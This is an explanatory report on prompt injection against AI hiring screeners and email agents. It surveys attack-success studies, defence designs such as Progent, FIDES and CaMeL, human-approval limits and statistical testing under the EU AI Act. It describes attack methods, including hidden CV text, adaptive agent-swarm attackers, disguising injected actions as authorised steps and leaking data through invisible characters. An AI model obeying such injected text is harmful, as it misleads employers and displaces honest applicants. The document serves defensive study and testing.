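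The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For a screener that reads 20,000 CVs a year, the scenario figure is a better guide to whether somebody will eventually find a wording that works. The attempt figure is more useful for estimating how often an average contestant would succeed.

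Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Of these, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The few attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 transferred best, succeeding 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A single template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Another family of attacks started with harmless material, such as a job application, before switching to commands.

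A provider therefore cannot rely on an unusual choice of model for protection, or assume that a more capable model is safer. In the contest, a model's score on difficult science questions was only weakly correlated with its resistance to attack, and with 13 models that correlation could easily be chance. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the contest worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, citing Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). That is a large improvement in a short time, but some of it may reflect familiarity with these particular attacks. They had become a static test, and Dziemian and colleagues had given participating laboratories the attacks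 on their own models to help them improve.

### Google DeepMind's test with harmless goals

In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated whether prompt injection had been solved or the known attacks had just stopped working. They built 100 artificial scenarios in which a model uses tools for a user and one tool result contains an attacker's text. In one, the user asks for a tutoring session, and the attacker's text in the booking confirmation is meant to make the model record blood-pressure readings in a health tracker.

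Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose injected goals that do no obvious harm, such as adding an unwanted entry to a health tracker. A model may refuse to send passwords to a stranger because it recognises theft, yet follow a less alarming command from the same source. Harmless goals therefore test whether a model can ignore an outsider's instructions, separately from what it knows about security. The researchers also argue that harmless steps can add up to an attack. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to ransomware.

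This choice makes the test unusually relevant to the screener. A request for a higher score looks no more dangerous than a request to log a reading, so a model that resists injection mainly by recognising criminal requests would be unlikely to refuse it. The results may be too pessimistic for attacks that steal data.

The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents could try a text on the target, see how close it came to succeeding, read a table of the best attempts so far and leave notes for one another. Each could make 20 attempts, so the group had up to 320 per scenario. The targets' results below are for attacks by Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model in the study.

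| Target model | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after up to 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves. They are easier to check for backdoors, but on this evidence a provider that chose one would get much weaker resistance to injection and would have to compensate with other defenses elsewhere in the system.

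Even the best result is less reassuring than the contest figure of under 1%, but the two are consistent. If the agents used all 320 attempts in each of the 66 scenarios where they never succeeded, they failed more than 21,000 times and succeeded 34 times, a success rate of under 0.2% per attempt. With only 100 scenarios, the 66% could be off by about nine points in either direction.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the attacker. When three weaker Gemini models did the attacking, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every scenario for 150 attempts. A good result therefore soon goes out of date, because next year's applicants will have better models than this year's testers. The attacking agents also did better when they could read the target's reasoning, so a provider that lets candidates answer questions in a chat should not show them the model's reasoning.

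Kurakin and colleagues tested the Gemini models with the product's outer safeguards switched off. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists some of these safeguards, including classifiers that screen content, the removal of suspicious web addresses and requests for the user's confirmation. Testing without them fits the aim of measuring the model's own resistance, since a filter that blocked the injected text would have hidden whether the model would have obeyed it. The 66% figure therefore applies to the models without those safeguards, not to a finished Google product.

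A smaller experiment with the safeguards on used AgentDojo scenarios, the older Gemini 3.6 Flash as the target and a different attacking model. The attackers still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on hardening the model alone. Developers usually also add code outside the model that limits what it can do.

### False alarms and honest applicants

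A filter can flag people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 200 of the screener's 20,000 CVs contain injected text, roughly the rate in the field data on real CVs. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of honest CVs would flag 190 CVs with injected text and 198 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVs with injected text | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Honest CVs | 198 | 19,602 | 19,800 |
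| All CVs | 388 | 19,612 | 20,000 |

More than half of the flagged applicants are honest. The filter is right about 99% of honest CVs, but there are 99 times as many honest CVs as manipulated ones, so a small error rate produces as many flags as a high detection rate. In general, if *p* is the share of manipulated CVs, *r* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of honest CVs that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

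*r* × *p* / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

For nine flags in ten to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of honest CVs.

A filter that looks only for commands would do much worse. With about 14 commands a year, the same error rates would give 13 correct flags and 200 false ones, so about one flag in sixteen would be correct. Adding a second filter does not help with this, and it doubles the false flags if each filter wrongly flags a different 1% of honest CVs.

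False alarms are also unlikely to affect all applicants equally. When Munirathinam added a detector to prompt-shield, false alarms rose from 0.9% to 3.8% on a set of 339 harmless texts that contain words typical of attacks. Ordinary CVs would probably trigger fewer. But security specialists who have tested chatbots for prompt injection, and people whose job is to write instructions for AI systems, will use these words in their CVs. The same CV will usually trigger the same filter, so an honest applicant could be rejected by every employer that uses the screener and never learn why.

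Whether this matters depends on what the system does with flagged CVs. If it rejects them automatically, and the employer normally interviews one applicant in twenty, about ten of the 198 honest applicants who were wrongly flagged would lose an interview. If only 5% of injections work, 200 manipulated CVs would produce ten undeserved high scores without the filter, which prevents nine or ten of them. The filter would therefore protect about ten honest applicants from being displaced, but about ten others would lose interviews and many more would lose their chance to be considered.

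Reviewing the flags by hand is feasible, since 388 flags a year at five minutes each take about 32 hours. If the suspicious text is invisible on the page, the system can leave it out and score the rest, which does not disadvantage an honest applicant whose file contains a stray watermark. If the text is visible, somebody other than the recruiter should read it first, so that a false alarm does not affect the recruiter's view of the candidate. An employer that still suspects manipulation should ask the applicant about it before deciding.

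## Limiting what a manipulated system can do

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt injection flaw in Anthropic's Claude extension for the Chrome browser in March 2026. A user only had to open a malicious web page for it to insert instructions and extract their data. In July, the firm Manifold Security reported another flaw in the extension, which Constantin (2026) describes in *AI agent security*. The extension ran any of nine built-in tasks in response to a click, but did not check that the click came from the user. Any other extension in the browser could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Claude did this silently if the user had allowed it to act without asking.

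The July flaw was a bug in ordinary code, not prompt injection, but both attacks were dangerous because the assistant could reach private data and act on it. A provider can restrict what the assistant can reach and do even if it cannot make the model reliable. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The provider assumes that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and uses program code to control what may happen next. This protection can fail if the code itself has a bug, as it did in July.

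### An assistant that reads and sends email

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise this week's messages about a project and send the summary to their manager. One message, from an outsider, contains a hidden command to forward the newest email in the mailbox to the outsider's address, and the model follows it.

The simplest protection is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. If the assistant only shows summaries on screen, the provider can leave out the email tool, and the command achieves nothing. This assistant does need to send email, so the provider could restrict it to addresses inside the company. That would stop the outsider from receiving anything, but the user could no longer have it email a customer. A fixed set of permissions is usually too loose for some tasks and too tight for others.

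### Rules checked at every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system that writes new rules for each task. Before the assistant reads any email, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls. Here the list would allow searching for messages about the project and sending email to the manager. Ordinary code checks every call against the list and blocks any that isn't on it, including an email to the outsider.

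Some tasks need permissions that nobody could predict, for instance when the user asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests. The language model can therefore propose changes to the rules during the task. A separate program checks whether a change would allow any call that the old rules blocked. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. Only 6% of the changes in the tests needed approval.

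On AgentDojo's simulated tasks, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% without making the agent noticeably less useful. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed change in this test to simulate a careless user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the protection depends on correct and complete rules, and that injected text may get the rules loosened.

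Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent independently, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They also wrote an adaptive attack that disguised the attacker's action as a routine, already authorised step so the model writing the rules would permit it.

| Tasks | Attack success, no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | User's tasks completed under attack, without and with Progent |
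|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% and 31.9% |
| Slack messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% and 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% and 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did not raise the average, which is encouraging because adaptive attacks had weakened filters and trained models. But the test covered only one weak model and one attack template, with eight user tasks in each group. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the politer wording also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions, so the low figure may partly reflect a poor attack. They did not try an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as putting confidential details into the email to the manager. The protection also required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

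### Labels that follow the data

Progent's rules cover which tool the assistant uses and with what details, but not where those details came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which keeps track of that. FIDES gives every piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything the system derives from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. A text based on two documents may go only to people allowed to read both.

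In the example, the outsider's message is untrusted. If the planning model reads it, everything the model does afterwards is untrusted too, and the code blocks the model from sending email. To avoid this, FIDES stores the messages under names such as "email 1" and shows the planning model only the names. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and writes the summary. The planning model then sends the summary to the manager without seeing it. The hidden command might still spoil the summary, but cannot change who receives it.

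Some tasks depend on what a message contains, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if somebody has asked for one. The second model can check the message and answer yes or no, and the planning model sees only that answer. One word is too short to contain a command, so Costa and colleagues suggest allowing the calendar entry. The answer can still be false, however, and the outsider may get an unwanted meeting added to the calendar.

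On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules enforced. With the same labels but no enforcement, 21 succeeded, so most of the improvement came from hiding untrusted text and the rest from blocking actions. But with GPT-4o, the model in the main test, FIDES completed only 59.0% of office tasks, compared with 75.0% for the unprotected agent, and only 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 98.8%. A stronger reasoning model did better. FIDES also relies on someone labeling the data correctly, and Narisetty and colleagues note that it treats data with a forgotten label as trusted.

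### Planning before reading

CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates planning from reading completely. One model receives the user's request but none of the emails, and writes a short program that finds this week's messages about the project, has them summarised, and sends the result to the manager. A second model, which has no tools, summarises the messages. The code that runs the program also records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks these records before each tool call. Because the plan is complete before either model reads the outsider's message, the message cannot add a step to it.

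*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach on a computer or network. A sandbox that allows outgoing email also allows an email that leaks data, but CaMeL can allow or block each message depending on where its contents came from.

According to figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its scope succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. For a company that sends a few hundred summaries a day, the protection is probably worth the extra tokens and lower completion rate. CaMeL is poorly suited to tasks in which the next step depends on what a message contains, because it has to fix its plan beforehand. CaMeL's developers also found ways to leak information indirectly, for example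 through whether an error occurs.

Most of the good results for all these designs come from tests against static attacks, as Narisetty and colleagues stress. The designs still deserve more confidence than filters, because no wording can make ordinary code skip a check. An attacker has to find a gap in the rules, a wrong label or a harmful use of a permitted action.

### Checking what comes out

Code can also check a model's output before anyone receives it. In April 2026, Deep and colleagues put three secrets, including a login token, into a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker revised its approach after each round of ten attempts. They compared nine set-ups, including security instructions, input filters and a ranking of instructions. The attacker extracted all or nearly all of the secrets within 277 rounds against every defence used alone except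 one. That one, a filter in the application's code that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

This is an easy case because the provider knows the secrets in advance, the list is short, and a program can look for exact matches without understanding the answer. The filter would miss a secret that the model paraphrased, encoded or spelled out letter by letter. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also counted leaks by exact matching, so an encoded secret could have passed the filter and gone uncounted. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's products.

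The other defences worked better together than alone. With all of them except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, but none extracted a complete secret. A provider can also avoid most of the problem by keeping passwords and tokens out of the prompt.

An output filter is much less useful for the email assistant, since nobody can list every confidential fact in a mailbox. It is even less useful for the CV screener's scores. Code can check that a score is a whole number from 0 to 100, but an undeserved 91 would still pass that check.

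### When the harm is the score

The designs above work well for the screener's tools. The model that reads CVs needs no tools. Ordinary code can save its score under the applicant who uploaded the file and fill in emails from fixed templates. A command to send out other applicants' details would then have no effect, because the model has neither the details nor any way to send them.

None of this protects the score that the screener is supposed to produce and save. Research on these designs largely leaves out attacks on this kind of output. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different, genuine hotel, because an attacker who controls the hotel's information could mislead a person in the same way. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that only altered text, and CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude them. The near-zero attack rates are therefore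 weak evidence about a system whose output is a judgement. The reason for excluding the hotel attacks also does not apply to hidden text in a CV, which would not mislead a person reading the page.

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured attacks on candidate scores. The study matched 1,000 LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements and had language models rate each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack counted as successful if the planted text raised the rating, and some types succeeded more than 80% of the time. Warning the model in its prompt reduced attacks by 10.1% but increased wrongful rejections by 12.5%. Fine-tuning a model to detect foreign instructions reduced attacks by 15.4% and increased wrongful rejections by 10.4%. Combining the two defences reduced attacks by only 26.3%, so the provider has to change how the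 screener reads and scores CVs.

The most useful change is to give the model only the text that is visible on the page. The software turns each page into an image, recognises the text in it and passes only that text to the model. This removes white text on a white page, whether it is a command or a list of skills. Zhang and colleagues show why this is better than looking for suspicious wording. They ran three existing injection detectors on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two detectors found only 5 and 7 of the 100. The third found 87, but fewer than 1% of the CVs it flagged contained hidden text.

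Text recognition makes mistakes, especially with tables and columns, and it may read print too small or faint for a person to notice. The provider can discard text below a chosen size or contrast. Zhang and colleagues' rules, for example, flagged type smaller than 4 points. Their image-comparing detector does more than this measure requires and would cost about $268 for 20,000 CVs, so cost is not much of an obstacle. But this measure does not address manipulation in visible text.

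**Extracting fixed fields** deals with most visible commands. One model reads the CV and fills in a form with years of experience, qualifications from a fixed list and dates of employment. Ordinary code, or a second model that never sees the CV, calculates the score from the form. The form has no field for a command requesting a top score. A command could still cause the first model to enter ten years of experience instead of two, so the form should include the passage that supports each entry. Code can check that the passage appears on the visible page, and a recruiter can check that it supports the entry.

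Fields do not protect against false facts and may make them more effective. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants prefer hiding skills to hiding commands partly because screening software copies skills straight into its fields. A form also leaves out anything its designer did not anticipate, such as a good explanation for a career break.

Scoring each CV separately limits how many people one manipulated CV can harm. If the model compares 50 CVs in a single prompt, a sentence in one of them can lower the scores of the other 49. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a separate model run for each document, with an output too restricted to pass on a command. Ordinary code then sorts the scores. A manipulated CV can still move up, but it displaces at most one applicant from the shortlist. Because the model no longer compares candidates directly, the provider needs a detailed scoring guide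 to keep the scores consistent.

**Re-scoring without suspect passages** shows whether those passages changed the score. Suppose a CV scores 91 with its hidden text and 62 without it. The employer should use the 62, and the provider learns that this kind of text can raise scores on its system. Models can give slightly different scores to the same text, so the provider should run each version several times before giving much weight to a small gap.

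This works less well on visible text, because removing a real qualification also lowers the score. A large drop is suspicious only if the passage contains nothing about the candidate's abilities. The test also takes more computing, because removing 20 passages one at a time means 21 scorings per CV, or 420,000 for all 20,000 applicants. If the employer interviews one applicant in twenty, testing only the shortlist takes 21,000 scorings.

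### Does human approval work?

Most of these designs refer a decision to a person when the code cannot settle it, and the screener leaves the final decision to a recruiter. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted how often different agents would need a person's input on AgentDojo. Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and plans its work to avoid unnecessary requests for input.

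| Agent, using the o3-mini model | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Adds labels and asks only when a rule blocks an action | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Reducing the number of approval requests matters because people who see many of them start to approve them without reading, which is called confirmation fatigue. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email instead of each action that follows from it. An email with ten tasks then needs only one approval, but a user who wrongly vouches for it permits all ten tasks.

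Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would recognise and stop every attack, so their figures measure how much work approval takes, not how well it protects. Shi and colleagues similarly assumed a user with strong security awareness when they found that manual approval cut attack success against Progent to 0%. When they approved everything automatically, attack success was still only 1.0%. The rules therefore provided nearly all the protection, and even a perfect reviewer could lower attack success by only one more percentage point.

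Reviewers can also approve a harmful action because part of it is hidden from them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that hides stolen data in an outgoing email as invisible characters, so even an attentive user would approve it. Approval works best when requests are rare and the reviewer can check them against something the attacker does not control, such as the manager's address in the company directory.

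A recruiter's review of a shortlist does not meet these conditions well. The recruiter sees the manipulated CV with a high score already attached, and never sees the applicant it displaced. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to agents that work largely on their own. The rules fit the screener better because it stops after each shortlist and waits for a person, but that person needs time and evidence to disagree with the shortlist.

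The provider can help by showing the supporting passages first and the score only after the recruiter has formed a view. At ten minutes each, reading 1,000 shortlisted CVs this way would take about 167 hours a year. The recruiter should also ask for proof of any qualification that decides whether someone gets an interview, since software cannot detect an invented degree from the CV alone.

The recruiter should also read some rejected CVs, especially those just below the cut-off. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and 25 get interviews, two of them with manipulated CVs. The two honest applicants they displaced are in 26th and 27th place. A recruiter who reads the next five CVs below the cut-off will see both, whereas five chosen at random from the 475 rejected CVs would include at least one of them only about 2% of the time. A few random CVs are still worth reading, because a backdoor that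 penalises one university's graduates could put those graduates anywhere in the ranking.

Employers can test whether their recruiters notice manipulation by adding a few fictitious CVs with known false claims to the shortlists and counting how many the recruiters question. If most go unquestioned, the provider should not rely on human review when it judges whether the residual risk is acceptable.

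## Testing and setting pass marks

Planting fictitious CVs tests the recruiters. The software company also has to find out how often attacks on the screener itself succeed. Article 9 of the AI Act requires it to do this before putting the screener on the market, and at earlier stages where appropriate, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds (limits on how often something may go wrong) it has set beforehand.

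The draft standard from CEN and CENELEC has about four pages on testing. Its headings cover tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests, confidentiality tests, tests that try to exploit the model or algorithm, and composite tests by a red team (people who play the attacker). Others cover the life-cycle events that trigger a test, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria, which are the pass marks. The acceptance criteria take up less than a page, which leaves little room for separate figures for different kinds of system. No heading covers whether the system is still useful with its defences in place.

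*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* lists a single check for resistance to attack, which is whether the provider carries out red teaming. A provider could pass it with a very weak test.

### What counts as a failure

The company first has to decide which harm it is counting. It could easily record whether the model obeyed an injected command, but an applicant loses something only if the outcome changes. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, an open-source defence and test set for CV screening, counts an attack as successful in any of three cases:

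- the screener obeys the command;
- the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100 compared with the same CV without the planted text;
- the verdict improves to the top category.

Comparing each CV with its own clean version is a good idea, because a strong candidate would score well without cheating. This is a form of metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes something that should not matter and checks that the result stays the same. ETSI covers the method in a report on testing the security of AI.

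A ten-point margin is too coarse near the cut-off, where two points can be enough to put someone on the shortlist. For the screener, it is better to count a failure whenever planted text shortlists an applicant who would not otherwise be there. Scores also vary a little between runs, so the company should score each clean CV several times and use test candidates far enough below the cut-off that this variation cannot lift them over it.

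Attacks that extract other applicants' data or alter records need a separate count, because an average that included inflated scores would hide them.

### What the attacker knows and how often they can try

A success rate means little without a description of the attacker. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to turn test attacks into better defences, notes that some researchers use "adaptive" for an attacker who knows how the defence works, and others for one who revises the text after each try. A typical applicant has neither advantage, but a CV-writing service could have both.

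The company should test against both kinds of attacker. The stronger one should know the screener's prompt, scoring guide and defences, because the company cannot count on keeping these secret from every customer's staff for years.

It also has to fix the number of tries. A single try is realistic for most applicants, but the search programs that He and colleagues used made about 250 tries per task, and the agents in Google DeepMind's study made up to 320. A limit of 100 is a reasonable compromise for a small company if it reports the limit with the result.

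The company must also specify whether its attack success rate is per attempt or per scenario. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The per-scenario rate is the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeds, and it rises as the attacker gets more attempts.

### Which attacks to use

Static attacks are easy to run and the company can repeat them exactly, so they are good for checking whether an update has weakened a defence. They are much less useful for judging how a defence will perform against an attacker who revises the text, as Nasr and colleagues showed with twelve published defences. Narisetty and colleagues cite another example, a detector called Attention Tracker, which scored a perfect 1.00 on standard test sets for ranking attacks above harmless text. On a different set it missed 69% of the attacks, and it missed all of them once the attacker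 added some separator characters.

Adaptive attacks come closer to what a determined attacker would do, but they cost more and their results depend on the attacker's skill. The company therefore needs to run static attacks after every change and adaptive ones before every release, using the strongest attacking model it can afford.

A test report should give the result for the most successful attack as well as the average. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness in image-recognition models. The gap may differ in language models, but the worst case still matters because attackers will use whichever method works best.

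For the screener, the test attacks have to include hidden text that lists skills or invented qualifications. More than 90% of the hidden text in real CVs was of this kind, but most published test sets contain only commands. Synthetic CVs are the simplest to test with. Article 9 also allows testing in real-world conditions, but Article 60 then normally requires the applicants' informed consent.

### Measuring usefulness at the same time

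A CV screener that refuses to score any CV resists every attack but can't do its job. Milder versions of this problem are common. He et al. used standard methods to train a small Llama model on successful attacks, and the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40.2% to as little as 15.5%. Someone who looked only at the attack success rate could have mistaken some of that damage for better security.

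They therefore measured how often attacks worked, how often the agent completed the user's task despite an attack, and how often it did so when there was no attack. In the standard training method that they describe, each attacked run earns credit according to

credit = *u* × (1 − *a*)

where *u* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and *a* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. An agent that stops work as soon as it sees something suspicious earns nothing. The screener's provider can score its tests in the same way, by giving credit only if a manipulated CV receives about the score that its clean version deserves.

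### How many tests are enough?

A test with no successful attacks does not prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate per attempt is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no successful attempts in 300 is about 5%. A company that sees none in 300 can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. It cannot say the rate is below 0.1%, because a screener with a true rate of 0.5% would also show no successful attempts in 300 about 22% of the time.

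As a rule of thumb, a run of *n* attempts without a success supports a success rate below 3/*n*. To support a rate below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

A rule that allows no successful attacks will fail some good products by chance. The company can avoid most of these failures by running a larger test and allowing one or two successful attacks.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed to support a rate below 1% | Chance that a screener with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
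|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The company has to choose a row before it sees any results. If it plans 299 attempts, sees one success and then decides to allow one, it no longer has evidence for a success rate below 1%.

Repeating a failed test causes a similar problem. A screener with a true rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of passing the 299-attempt test by luck. If the company may run the test up to ten times without changing the product and report only a pass, that chance rises to about 40%. The technical documentation should therefore list every run, including failures, and the company should rerun the test only after a real change to the screener.

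After a repair, the company also needs to test with new attacks. It will have used the old ones to find and fix the problem, so passing them again shows only that the repair works on those texts. A simple way to do this is to withhold part of the test set from the people who build the screener.

### Why repeated tries do not simply add up

The formula for *n* failures also gives the chance that at least one of *k* independent tries succeeds:

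1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each try has a 1% chance of success and tries are independent, an attacker with 100 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But tries against the same target are rarely independent, as the late-2025 results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. The last column of this table comes from a simple model that assumes attacks never succeed in some cases.

| Tries | Measured success | If all tries were independent | If 37% of cases never give way |
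|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The formula that treats tries as independent estimates the attacker's success rate fairly well for ten tries but far too high for a hundred, probably because some cases are much harder than others. In the simple model, the attacker has no chance of success in 37% of the cases and a 7.5% chance per try in the rest. The attacker succeeds in nearly all of the easier cases within the first few dozen tries, and further tries on the hard ones achieve nothing.

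Other mixtures of easy and hard cases would fit about as well, and the figures do not show that 37% of the cases are safe, since a better attacker or a thousand tries might break some of them. But the example shows how little a single-try rate reveals about repeated tries. If 4.7% of the cases failed every time and the rest never did, the rate after 100 tries would still be 4.7%, whereas it would be 99% if every case were equally hard. A provider that knows only the single-try rate can't tell which is closer to the truth, so it has to measure repeated tries directly.

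Narisetty and colleagues describe the test as simulated coding work, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes it as a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan and does not mention coding. Some competing models had attack success rates as high as 92% on that benchmark. The pattern over repeated tries is the same in both accounts, but the figures are a poor guide to any particular product.

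### Newer figures

Results for later models depend heavily on the environment the model works in. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A screener's provider that relied only on the coding result would have badly underestimated the model's vulnerability.

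VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts in browser tests without safeguards and 0.5% with them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on its successor, Claude Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

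The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is real progress, and the comparison is fair because both figures come from the same test. A comparison with Opus 4.5's 33.6% after ten tries would overstate the improvement because Anthropic has since changed its tests. When it released Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026, for example, it assessed the model's resistance to injection partly with a new benchmark.

By the rule of thumb, no successes in 129 scenarios supports a success rate below about 2.3% for scenarios of the same kind, which do not include scoring CVs. The browser result also applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company that builds a screener on the same model has to supply and test its own safeguards.

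### One attack counted thousands of times

Sellers sometimes advertise that their product has faced thousands of successful test attacks. He et al. examined how informative such a number is. They used two published programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which each train a language model to write injections by rewarding it for successes. Both programs attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks.

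| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks broken at least once | 33% | 69% |
| Successful attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Worst result against new attacks after retraining on the collection | 27.5% of tasks | 47.5% of tasks |

PISmith looked like the better tester, yet the model that He and colleagues retrained on its larger collection was easier to break. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the last row represents 11 and 19 tasks out of only 40, all chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them. The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other set-ups, but the gap in all three was only one or two tasks. This comparison alone would not prove much.

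The study's analysis of attack strategies is more informative. A language model described how each successful attack worked, such as by pretending the user's task was already finished or presenting the attacker's task as an item on a to-do list. A program then reduced these descriptions to a set of recurring strategies, and another model rated how fully those strategies explained attacks from a separate collection. For both attack programs, the ratings stopped improving early, although the number of successful attacks kept growing. Both had checks to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

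He and colleagues' own program gives the attacker an extra reward for using a strategy it has not tried before. On a scale where 1 is a complete explanation, the program eventually reached ratings of about 0.60 and 0.77 on two models, compared with 0.20 and 0.35 for RL-Hammer. The size of the advantage is uncertain because language models produced these ratings and the program had trained on a similar score.

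Duplicates also make the statistics misleading. Suppose the screener's provider pastes three commands into 100 CVs each and sees no successes in the 300 attempts. The model may resist only those three commands. As a test of how often a new wording would work, this counts as three attempts, and no successes in three attempts supports only a rate below 63%. A test report should therefore give the number of different strategies and wordings as well as the number of attempts.

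### A zero built into the test

ResumeShield tests a defence for CV screening and reports an attack success rate of zero, so a provider might be tempted to rely on it. Barach created 104 synthetic CVs, 72 of them with injected commands. Without a defence, all 72 attacks succeeded. The defence filters out hidden text and known commands, then places the remaining text between markers, called a fence, with an instruction to treat everything inside as data. No attacks succeeded against the full defence or the fence alone, while 12 succeeded against the filters alone.

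The test simulated the screener with a short program instead of a language model. The program's fixed rule was to obey commands outside the fence and ignore those inside, so no attack inside the fence could succeed, whatever its wording. Repeating the test would add no evidence, because the program always gives the same answer.

Barach acknowledges this limit and expects a higher rate with a real model, but argues that the order would hold, with the fence ahead of the filters. That order depends on the same rule. With real models, Nasr and colleagues nearly always got past spotlighting, which also marks untrusted text.

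The test of ResumeShield's detectors is more useful because it did not depend on the simulated screener. The detectors missed four CVs, all of which had the command in visible text. That is a good reason to test hidden and visible text separately.

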